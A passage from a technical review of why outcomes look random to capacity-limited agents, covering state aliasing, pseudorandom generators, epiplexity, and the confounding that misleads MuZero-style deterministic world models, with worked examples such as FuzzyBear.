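Their example of such an environment is Rule 110, another deterministic cellular automaton. The error of their neural networks did fall roughly as a power of the number of layers, but their agent saw only some of the cells, so part of what it could not predict came from hidden state.

### Merging states that the input tells apart

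An agent with fewer internal codes than there are states has to merge some states. If it sorts 1,000 positions into 100 codes, at least one code must cover ten or more positions. Networks also merge states when they have plenty of capacity. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) found this in a maze with only three states.

The agent starts at a junction. If it goes right, it loses 0.5 points and reaches a near dead end. If it goes left, it loses 0.7 points and reaches a far one. At either dead end, it chooses between left and right again. Right is the better choice at both, earning 0.7 points at the near one and 1 point at the far one. The best plan is therefore to go left and then right, for a total of 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for going right twice.

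The agents were recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, the network received an unambiguous label for its position. Its hidden state had two numbers, more than enough for three positions. El Asri and Trischler trained the networks with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more or less probable based on the reward that followed. Over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes, the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, failed to find the best plan 14 times, and the GRU, another common type, failed 10 times. In every failed run, the agent settled on going right twice. In a failed GRU run that they tracked, the hidden states for the two dead ends quickly became almost identical.

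Two variations suggest that the training signal is the cause. Originally, the right action was "right" in both dead ends, so policy-gradient training does little to make the networks distinguish them. When the experimenters swapped the rewards in the near dead end, so that the two dead ends required different actions, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed four times. In the other variation, they trained the networks to estimate the value of each action, which requires telling the dead ends apart because the correct estimate is 0.7 in one and 1 in the other. The LSTM then failed five times and the GRU twice, which the experimenters attributed to too little exploration.

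Simpler models without recurrence, including logistic regression, never failed, so size cannot explain the failures. When the agent had to answer with two tokens, failures rose to 46 out of 50 if the dead ends shared the same best answers, compared with five if they did not.

An agent that has merged the dead ends into a single state sometimes gets a reward of 0.7 for going right from that state and sometimes gets 1. The reward therefore looks random to the agent, even though the maze is deterministic and fully visible, and the network's input contained everything needed to tell the dead ends apart.

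### An answer that takes too long to compute

A pseudorandom generator is the clearest example of how too little computation can make an environment look random. It is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string of bits. The seed fixes every bit of the output, so anyone who knows the program and the seed can reproduce the whole string. An observer who knows the program but has seen only the output so far may not have enough computation to predict the next bit.

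Cryptographers require that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from truly random bits, except with an advantage that becomes negligible as the seed grows. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Equivalently, no such algorithm can use the bits so far to predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that generators this strong exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

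The seed is hidden at first, as in the door example, but after 200 bits of output from a 128-bit seed, almost certainly only one seed fits what the observer has seen. In the terms of Bonet's deterministic POMDPs, the observations have narrowed the belief state to a single possible state. The observer still cannot compute that belief state, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds, and a computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

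Statistical tests are a poor guide to whether a generator is this strong, because they check only for particular regularities, while the cryptographic definition covers every fast algorithm. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), for example, a generator built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, passed most of the tests designed by the US standards institute NIST. That result does not rule out a fast algorithm that could tell the generator's output from random numbers.

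### Which part of the data is noise depends on the observer

Shannon entropy does not account for an observer's limits. A generator that expands 128 random bits into a million produces output with at most 128 bits of entropy, since a deterministic program cannot add any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that do account for these limits.

They start from a two-part code, which describes data in two pieces. One piece is a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The other is the actual data *x*, which takes log₂(1/*P*(*x*)) bits to specify once the program is known. A more detailed program costs more bits itself but can shorten the description of the data. The restriction to a limited observer is that the program must be able to calculate probabilities, and draw samples, within a time limit *T*. Among the programs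 that satisfy it, the best is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\},$$

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and *X* stands for the random data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected length of the other piece is its time-bounded entropy:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with time *T* can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains as noise. A million fair coin flips have a million bits of noise and almost no structure, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A million pushes at the door have little of either, because a short program describes the cycle and two more bits give the starting tick.

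For a strong generator with a *k*-bit seed and *n* bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that to polynomial-time observers the output is almost all noise:

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{poly}} \le n+c,\qquad S_{\text{poly}}\le c+n\varepsilon(k).$$

Here *ε*(*k*) is the negligible advantage from the definition of the generator, and *c* is a constant. The million-bit output has about a million bits of noise and almost no structure, like the coin flips.

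Without the time limit, a program could test every seed and give probability only to strings that some seed produces. If writing down the generator takes 5,000 bits, the total description shrinks from about 1,000,000 bits to about 5,128, of which 5,000 are structure and 128 are noise. Removing the time limit therefore eliminates nearly all of the apparent noise without changing the string.

In general, a longer time limit admits new programs and excludes none, so the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy can only fall or stay level. When the models are neural networks, Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will usually raise epiplexity and lower time-bounded entropy, but they note exceptions. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, an observer with limited time can gain a lot by learning a catalogue of moving shapes and how they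 interact, while an observer with unlimited time needs only the few lines that state the rule.

To estimate the two quantities, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the data. The loss at the end of training indicates the noise, and the area between the loss curve and its final level roughly measures how much structure the network learned. They tested this on rings of 64 cells, like the lamps, by training language models to predict the pattern 48 ticks after a given starting pattern. Under Rule 15, which is periodic, the loss soon reached its minimum. Under Rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure. Under Rule 30, the models made no progress, although their input contained the whole state.

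This does not make Rule 30 as hard as a cryptographic generator. A conventional program needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates to get the answer, which takes far less than a second. The experiment showed that these networks did not learn to do the calculation with the computation they had. When Finzi and colleagues cut the task to eight ticks, a transformer learned to predict forwards as well as is possible, but it persistently fell short when it had to work out the earlier pattern from the later one.

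### Can transformers learn to predict pseudorandom numbers?

Many generators in everyday use do not aim for cryptographic strength, and transformers can learn some of them. One of the simplest kinds is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last:

$$x_{t+1} = (a\,x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

The modulus *m* sets the number of possible values. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, the sequence starting at 1 is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, and then it repeats. The order looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat as 1, 0, 3, 2. When *m* is a power of two and the sequence runs through every value, the lowest binary digit has period 2, and each higher digit has twice the period of the one below it.

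Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that transformers learn to use this. They tested the networks on sequences with values of *a* and *c* that had not occurred in training, so each network had to infer the pattern from the numbers in its context. To predict the next number, a one-layer network looked back by the largest power of two that its context allowed, copied the low digits, which had repeated, and used other earlier numbers to work out the high ones. Its accuracy jumped each time the context reached another power of two. A two-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy with a modulus of 2³². If the modulus was also new to the network, the task required at least three layers.

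Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to permuted congruential generators, which include the default generator in the widely used numerical library NumPy. These run a linear congruential generator internally, then shift, combine, rotate and cut off its digits before producing output. As a result, some of the state is hidden from the predictor, and the calculation is also harder.

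| Generator | Network | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential, *m* = 2³² | 2 layers | 100% with enough context |
| Linear congruential with only the top bit visible, *m* = 2¹⁶ | 4 layers | 95% at the 256th output |
| Permuted, *m* = 2¹⁶, 8-bit output | 4 layers | Nearly 100% after 128 outputs |
| Permuted, *m* = 2²², 11-bit output | 4 layers, 52 million parameters | Over 90% after about 1,000 outputs |

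The networks needed about ½√*m* outputs from the permuted generators before their accuracy passed 90 per cent. For the linear generators, the number needed grew only as the fourth root of *m*. The larger networks needed half as many outputs as the smaller ones to reach the same accuracy.

NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held that far, a network would have to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs before it could predict the rest. Yet Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the internal state from just 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the multiplier and the modulus. So 64 numbers that look like noise to a general-purpose learner can be enough to predict all the others. The networks in these studies were also small, so their failures are weak evidence about what much larger networks could learn.

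### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that an agent is normally too small for its environment. When Javed presented this "big world hypothesis" at the University of Alberta, Amii (2023), Alberta's machine intelligence institute, summarised it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Their 2024 paper describes the agent as "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in University of Edinburgh lecture slides).

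In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. He concludes that an agent's model of the world can only be a severe approximation, and that the agent should keep learning so that the approximation suits the part of the world it is currently in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that an agent is part of its environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that model would need to be as big as the whole agent.

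Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment is a computer of unlimited size that can run any algorithm and in which each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. The Game of Life is an example. The agent is a program running in a finite patch of these cells, some of which hold its internal state while others serve as its inputs and outputs. They assume every transition is deterministic.

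If the agent's inputs cover the whole boundary through which the rest of the environment affects it, the agent faces a POMDP. Because its patch is finite, its capacity is also finite, so there are sequences of behaviour it can never produce. Enlarging the agent helps, but any finite agent still has this limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, "interactivity". Let *K* be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity is then

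$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}).$$

Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but easy to derive from its past. An agent that maximises a practical version of interactivity, based on prediction errors, is provably limited by its capacity and does worse if it ever stops learning. In an experiment where the agent observed only its own actions, deep linear networks sustained interactivity and achieved more of it as they grew, especially with added layers. Interactivity collapsed in deep networks with the usual non-linear units.

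The formal results support less than the name suggests. The embedded agent faces a POMDP, so it has both limited capacity and hidden state, and the theorems don't isolate the effect of capacity. The proof that the agent can't produce some behaviour doesn't show that a given task requires that behaviour. An agent that only has to open the door needs two bits to track the clock, however large the universe around it. The need to learn for ever is proved only for agents that seek interactivity, and an agent with an ordinary goal may eventually have nothing more to learn. Theoretical work cited in the Edinburgh slides also bounds how much a small agent loses in a complex environment.

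### Is this only underfitting?

A sceptic could reply that this is just underfitting, which happens when a model is too small or has had too little training. If so, a better network would remove the apparent randomness, and there would be no need for a separate category.

Liu and colleagues separate the excess loss caused by prediction error from the loss caused by missing information. A larger network with the same input can reduce the prediction error, but not the loss from missing information. If the agent saw something but did not retain it, it needs a better memory to supply that information to the predictor. The error that Kumar and colleagues define comes entirely from missing information, because they assume that the agent makes the best possible use of the information in its agent state.

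| Why the outcome looks random | Part of the excess loss | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw the relevant fact but did not keep it | Missing information | More memory, or a better choice of what to keep |
| The network merges inputs that differ | Prediction error | A different training signal, or more room if there are too few codes |
| The answer takes too long to compute | Prediction error | More computation, possibly far more than anyone has |
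| No observation ever revealed the relevant fact | Neither, since the full history lacks it too | A new observation |

Liu and colleagues' tests on phone screens show both kinds of loss. Three world models, each with 8 billion parameters, never got both members of a matched pair right when given only the current screen and the action, because the two inputs were identical. Adding the raw history supplied the necessary evidence, but the models still got both right in only 5 to 16 per cent of pairs. When given the correct hidden state directly, they got both right in 70 to 89 per cent. These accuracy scores don't measure the two loss terms, but the failures that remained with the full history can only be errors in using it.

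Prediction error is underfitting in the broad sense, and better training can reduce some of it without a larger network. The maze agents stopped merging the dead ends when the training signal changed. Similarly, in Tao and Barkeshli's experiments with a modulus of 2²⁰, networks that started from random weights were stuck at 4 per cent accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Networks of the same design that started from weights trained on a smaller modulus skipped the long plateau and learned the sequences. Someone who had seen only the failed runs might have attributed the remaining loss to chance or to a network that was too small.

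A cryptographic generator is different because no information is missing once its output determines the seed. The full bit that a guesser loses on every symbol therefore counts as prediction error. "Underfitting" is an accurate description of this, but if strong generators exist, no feasible increase in the network's capacity will noticeably reduce the loss.

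## What goes wrong when MuZero plans with one outcome for each action?

MuZero plans with a model that predicts exactly one next situation for each action. One prediction is enough in a deterministic environment whose full state the agent can see and represent. When hidden state, limited capacity or intrinsic chance makes an outcome look random, one predicted situation may have to stand for several possible ones. What the model learns to predict for that situation then depends on how the agent behaved while it gathered the training data.

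### How MuZero learns its model

Schrittwieser and colleagues built the model from three neural networks:

$$x^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,x^k)=g(x^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(x^k).$$

The representation function *h* turns the observations so far into a first latent state, *x*⁰. The dynamics function *g* takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. For each latent state, the prediction function *f* estimates a policy *p*, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value *v*. The tree search uses both estimates.

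To train the networks, MuZero picks a moment *t* from a recorded game and computes *x*⁰ from the observations up to that moment. It then runs *g* forward for *K* = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent really went on to take, and adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^k)+\ell^{v}(y_{t+k},v^k)\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r^k)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Each *ℓ* measures the distance between a target and a prediction. The target π is the share of visits the tree search gave to each action at that point in the real game, and *u* is the reward the agent received. The value target *y* is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The last term keeps the networks' weights, θ, from growing too large.

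This loss does not compare the latent state with a real screen or with the true state of the environment, so the latent state can contain anything that helps to predict rewards, values and policies. During the five steps, the model receives only the agent's actions, not the observations between them, which the agent used to choose its later actions.

Because *g* is a deterministic function, the same starting point and sequence of actions always lead to the same latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not model transitions with several possible results, leaving them to future work.

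### One latent state for several outcomes

The aim behind this kind of model is value equivalence: the model need not resemble the environment, provided that planning with it gives the same values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise using the Bellman update, the standard step by which planners pass values back from later states to earlier ones. For a policy π and any function *v* that assigns numbers to states, the update is

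$$(B_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

where γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Whether a model counts as equivalent depends on the set of policies and the set of functions. As either set grows, fewer models qualify, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies. A model can therefore be equivalent for the policies that produced its data but wrong about a better policy that the planner is looking for.

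Suppose that an action leads, with equal probability, to a situation worth 1 or to one worth 0. The single latent state that follows the action has to be worth 0.5. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a deterministic model can match this average value one step ahead, even in a random environment. Their proof assumes that the states form a connected space and that values vary continuously over it. Some state must then be worth exactly the average, and the model can predict that state as the next one.

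That state may not resemble either of the real outcomes. Its value is right just after the action, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that planning from it will find the right next action.

### Why a planner walks into the forest

Rezende and colleagues use a small problem called FuzzyBear to illustrate what can go wrong. An agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 1/2. The agent sees which bear it is, then either hugs it or runs away.

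| | Hug | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 1 | 0 |
| Grizzly bear | −0.5 | 0 |

In a second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can instead stay at home for a reward of 0.6. It should always do so, because even an agent that hugs every teddy bear and runs from every grizzly earns on average only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in the forest.

Suppose that a model learns to predict the reward from the two actions alone, without being told which bear appeared. Someone who always hugged would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. The model does not learn this number, because the agent in its training data did not hug at random. Write *b* for the bear and π(hug | *b*) for the probability that the agent hugged that bear. Among the records in which the agent entered the forest and hugged, the share with bear *b* is

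$$P(b\mid\text{enter, hug})=\frac{P(b)\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b)}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b')}.$$

If the agent made the right choice nine times in ten, it hugged 90 per cent of the teddy bears and 10 per cent of the grizzlies. The share of teddy bears among its hugs is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the model learns to predict

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-0.5)=0.85$$

for entering and hugging. A planner that compares 0.85 with the 0.6 for staying at home enters the forest. If the agent had hugged only teddy bears, the prediction would be 1.

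The error grows as the agent improves. For an agent that chooses correctly with probability α, the prediction is 1.5α − 0.5, which exceeds 0.6 once α is above about 0.73. Rezende and colleagues computed the exact predictions for 500 randomly generated policies and also found that the model overestimated by more as the policies improved.

The bear is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the result but is missing from the model's input. Hugging and high reward occur together in the data largely because friendly bears cause both. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical example in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

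The planner needs to know what would happen if it set the action itself, whichever bear appeared. Causal theory writes this with the do-operator:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(\text{enter}),do(\text{hug})]=\sum_b P(b)\,r(b,\text{hug})=0.25.$$

The agent's behaviour, π, does not appear in this formula. The formula weights each bear by the probability of meeting it, whereas the model's prediction weighted each bear by its share of past hugs.

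### Fixed plans and choices made after looking

The corrected figure of 0.25 is still too low for the forest as a whole. It is the value of the best plan that commits the agent to hugging before any bear appears. An agent that waits to see the bear earns 0.5.

| How the planner values the forest | Value | Choice if home pays 0.6 | Choice if home pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward after past hugs, from an agent that was right 90% of the time | 0.85 | Enter | Enter |
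| Best fixed sequence of actions | 0.25 | Stay | Stay |
| Best choice after seeing the bear | 0.5 | Stay | Enter |

When the reward for staying home is 0.6, considering only fixed sequences of actions leads to the right decision. If the reward were only 0.4, the agent should enter the forest, but a planner that considered only fixed sequences would stay home. Removing the confounding is therefore not enough, because the planner must also let its second action depend on what the agent will have seen.

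Rezende and colleagues do both with a backdoor variable, which stands between the confounder and the action and carries all of the confounder's influence on that action. Researchers often can't find such a variable in the outside world, but an agent is a program, and its designers can record any step between its internal state and its action. The simplest choice is the action that the agent intended before it added any random exploration. If *i* is the intended action, the reward from hugging is

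$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(\text{enter}),do(\text{hug})]=\sum_i P(i\mid\text{enter})\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{enter},i,\text{hug}].$$

An agent might always intend to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, but occasionally do the opposite to explore. Half the time it intends to hug, and hugging then earns 1. The other half it intends to run, and if it hugs anyway it earns −0.5. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct.

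A planner can also choose a separate action for each intention. It hugs when the agent would have intended to hug and runs when the agent would have intended to run, so it values the forest at 0.5. Because the intention stands in for the bear, the model only has to predict which of two intentions will occur, without generating a picture of either animal.

The correction has two requirements. First, the agent must sometimes act against its intentions. Otherwise the records contain no cases of hugging a grizzly, and the reward for doing so can't be calculated. Second, the agent's intentions must depend on which bear it is facing. If they are random, each intention is equally likely with either bear, and the best value the planner can find is again 0.25. Rezende and colleagues note that an agent that does everything wrong is more useful than a random one, because the planner can reverse its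 intentions. For the other cases, they propose repeating the process, retraining the model on data from each improved policy.

They tested the correction by training models on data from an agent that was right 90 per cent of the time in the forest, then training a new policy entirely inside each model. The policy from the uncorrected model had a predicted reward of more than 0.6 but earned less. The corrected model produced the best policy and predicted its reward accurately.

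### If a hidden variable selects the bear

Nothing in the derivation requires the bear to be a matter of chance. Suppose that a clock out of the agent's sight decides which bear is in the forest: a teddy bear on even ticks and a grizzly on odd ones. The environment is now deterministic. If the agent arrives on even and odd ticks equally often and can't tell which is which, then for clock setting *u* and the bear *b*(*u*) that it determines,

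$$P(u\mid\text{enter, hug})=\frac{P(u)\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b(u))}{\sum_{u'}P(u')\,\pi(\text{hug}\mid b(u'))}.$$

The earlier formula applies with the clock in place of the coin. The shares are still 0.9 and 0.1, the model still predicts 0.85, and the planner still enters the forest.

Rezende and colleagues list models like MuZero's as causally correct in deterministic environments. This holds only if what the agent knows when it starts to plan determines the outcome, and fixed rules alone do not ensure that. The result would be the same if the bear were chosen by a pseudorandom generator too strong for the agent to predict.

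One of their experiments resembles the clock version. In a 3D maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right, and the agent started in a walled-off corridor where it could not see the food. A well-trained agent usually went to the correct side after looking. Given only the actions, the uncorrected model predicted food at the end of the path far too often, whereas the corrected model predicted it about half the time. Later in training, as the agent explored less, the corrected model also began to predict food too often.

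As with the locked door, memory helps if a clock determines the outcome, but not if a coin flip does. If the agent remembers its last visit and counts ticks, the representation function can encode the clock setting in the first latent state. The clock setting is then no longer a confounder, entering the forest has a single predictable result, and a model like MuZero's, which predicts one outcome for each action, is adequate.

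### Why MuZero did better than the example suggests

Rezende and colleagues ran a MuZero-style tree search on AvoidFuzzyBear, and it did surprisingly well even with the uncorrected model. With expectimax, a simpler method that computes the value of every branch to a fixed depth, the agent went into the forest whenever the search was deep enough to reach the hug. In an appendix, Rezende and colleagues examine MuZero's search trees and give four reasons for the difference.

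1. The value of the forest just after entering is correct. The agent decided to enter before any bear appeared, so the bear could not have influenced that decision. The search therefore starts with an accurate estimate that discourages it from going down the branch.
2. The policy network steers the search towards the agent's usual actions. If teddy bears are in the minority, hugging is not the most probable action after entering, and the search spends less time on the misleading prediction.
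3. MuZero averages the values from all the nodes it has visited below an action. The accurate first estimate is one of them, and its weight becomes small only after many rounds of search.
4. A search that also branches over chance outcomes has more branches to cover, so it cannot go as deep with the same number of rounds. It then relies more on the accurate estimate near the top.

The second reason can be shown with the agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, which hugs on half of its visits and runs on the other half. The model predicts 0.85 for hugging and 0 for running, which average to 0.425. The agent earns the same average in the forest: 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.425. Each prediction is biased as a guide to action, but their average is right if the search tries the two actions as often as the agent did. The average becomes too high when the search tries hugging more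 often because its prediction is higher.

These safeguards only reduce the problem. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with randomly moving ghosts, the uncorrected model earned visibly less than the corrected one with both search methods.

Atari games are deterministic by default, so a program might do well by exploiting sequences of actions that always work. In a supplement to the journal version of their paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe checking for this by training MuZero on the maze game Ms. Pac-Man with "sticky actions". At every step, the game had a 25 per cent chance of ignoring the selected action and repeating the previous one. They ran the training five times with sticky actions and five times without, and compared the learning curves.

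Sticky actions add only mild randomness. A repeated move usually shifts the character slightly, and the agent sees the result and can correct it at the next step. In the forest, a single unseen event changes the reward for the same action from 1 to −0.5. Even identical curves in the two settings would therefore be weak evidence of how MuZero copes with outcomes that call for opposite responses, and the check covered only one game.

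### Predictions for actions that the agent rarely takes

The policy network also protects the search in fully deterministic environments. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on the balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of the landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Atari's Breakout. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

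MuZero's predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the error grew with every further step, even for the agent's own policy. When He and colleagues ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, the error also rose as the sequences became less likely. Models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Searching more deeply in a model will not find a better policy if the model's predictions do not rank that policy higher.

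To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues then replaced the value network with simulated play inside the model and ran the search with and without guidance from the policy network. Without guidance, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, planning improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning with a perfect model did, and brought no improvement in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole showed that guidance kept the search close to the agent's usual actions, where the model's errors were smaller.

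These errors come from a lack of training data about unusual actions. They cannot come from several outcomes sharing one latent state, because all three environments were deterministic and fully visible. A deployed agent would have both problems at once, and both are smallest when the search stays close to the actions the agent usually takes. But a planner is useful to the extent that it finds better actions than those.

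Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) partly answer this question in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained an extra network to turn MuZero's latent states back into pictures, which got worse as the model predicted further ahead. In 9×9 Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the simulated games stayed close to the real ones despite some wrong stones. In three Atari games, they stayed close for the five steps covered in training, then diverged. MuZero still played well, and the researchers conclude that the search compensates for many of the model's errors, although very large search trees made MuZero play worse.

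The original MuZero results are consistent with this. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's play in Go kept improving with up to 100 times more search time than it had in training. In Atari, the gains were slight and stopped at about 100 rounds of search, which they attribute to the model being less accurate there.

### When the loss favours a wrong model

Jiang (2024) shows in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model able to represent several outcomes would not solve the problem if the training stayed the same. He considers a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which runs a model along the recorded actions to the end of the episode and scores only its predicted rewards.

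His first example has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it arrives in state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In C, these rewards are swapped. The recorded agent chose every action at random. The comparison is between the true model, which samples A or C, and a wrong model that always predicts a third state, B, in which both actions give 0.5.

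The true model samples its state independently of what happened, so half the time it samples A when the agent was in C, or the reverse. Its predicted reward is off by 1 in those cases, so its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 1/4. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the wrong model, however much data there is. An agent that looks before choosing can earn 1 every time in the real environment, but the wrong model gives that policy a value of 0.5.

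State B is the kind of stand-in that a model like MuZero's has to learn. Its predictions are right for every fixed sequence of actions, since going left earns 0.5 on average, but wrong for any plan that depends on what the agent sees. Unlike in the forest, the recorded agent ignored the state, so there was no confounding, and the error arises entirely because the planner doesn't account for what the agent will see before it acts.

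Voelcker and colleagues trace the extra loss to the variance of the model's own samples. For a model that samples its outcomes, the expected squared error is the squared difference between the predicted and true averages, plus the variance of the real outcomes, plus the variance of the model's samples. The true model in Jiang's example has the right average, but each of the two variances adds 1/4 to its loss. A model that predicts B has only the 1/4 from the real outcomes. Training therefore favours models whose predictions vary too little.

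Sampling from the model takes little compute, so one can draw several samples, estimate their variance and subtract it from the loss. This correction lowers the true model's loss in Jiang's example to 1/4. That is only the same as the wrong model's loss, because the corrected loss still compares averages for fixed sequences of actions.

A second bias affects the value network and is harder to remove. MuZero's loss trains the value of an imagined state on the return from a real one. If a perfect model imagines a teddy bear, the real episode will have contained a grizzly half the time, so the network learns to give the two bears similar values. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the values on real states instead. They found neither bias in models that predict a single outcome, even in random environments. This helps explain why the original MuZero, which used a deterministic model with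 this loss, worked as well as it did.

Their experiments on seven simulated humanoid and dog control tasks gave mixed results. Correcting the loss clearly helped a MuZero-style agent with a sampling model on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Sampling models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because sampling makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model.

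In Jiang's second example, the environment is deterministic. An episode has *H* steps, and at each one the agent goes left or right. The reward depends only on the last action, and is 1 for left and 0 for right. A wrong model predicts the correct reward for every sequence of actions except going right at every step, for which it predicts 100. An agent that acts at random produces that sequence with probability 1/2<sup>*H*</sup>, which for 30 steps is about once in a billion episodes. Until that happens, the wrong model has exactly the same loss as the correct one, but any thorough planner that uses it will go right every time and receive 0 instead of the predicted 100.

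A loss that also measured errors in the predicted states would expose the mistake quickly, because the wrong model's states record every earlier move and the real environment's states do not. MuZero runs its model for only five steps and also trains it on values and policies, so the one-in-a-billion figure does not apply to it directly. Jiang also notes that the simplified loss may be sound in some structured settings, such as linear control problems with Gaussian noise.

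### Do current planners have the same problem?

Two studies from 2026 differ on whether to train a model on rewards and values at all. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) examined five released sizes of TD-MPC2, a control agent whose loss belongs to the same family as MuZero's. The error in predicted rewards was small for every size, between 0.028 and 0.091. But the version with 317 million parameters had an error of 2.62 on a separate measure of the learned dynamics, compared with at most 0.91 for the others, and its return from planning collapsed to 0.9. The usual reward error barely reflected this failure, although dividing each error by the spread of its target ranked the models correctly.

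*VPFlow* (2026) found that when its model learned to predict the next latent state, the prediction error fell but planning got worse. On one task with images of a cube, the network settled on a latent state that was trivially easy to predict, and the agent never reached its goal. Training the model to predict values prevented this. The model used none of the usual techniques for preventing such a collapse, so the comparison favours value prediction only over state prediction without those safeguards.

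Many newer planners predict the next latent state with squared error, so they learn to predict the average of the possible latent states. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) shows that this can hide an irreversible failure. In its example, a path across ice reaches the goal in 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The path takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so a detour of 20 steps is better. The average of the latent states for crossing and falling matches neither outcome, and a planner given only this average takes the path across the ice.

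On a navigation task of this kind, a planner that used one predicted future succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, while every planner that sampled several futures reached at least 96.5 per cent. Over four tasks, the full method succeeded 70.1 per cent of the time with one future and 91.4 per cent with eight. More search did not make up the difference. With 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans, the one-future planner gained 10 percentage points on the ice task and almost nothing on the other three. But on three tasks with moving objects, the new method did worse than agents that learned to act without planning, mainly because the planner failed there even when the risk was removed.

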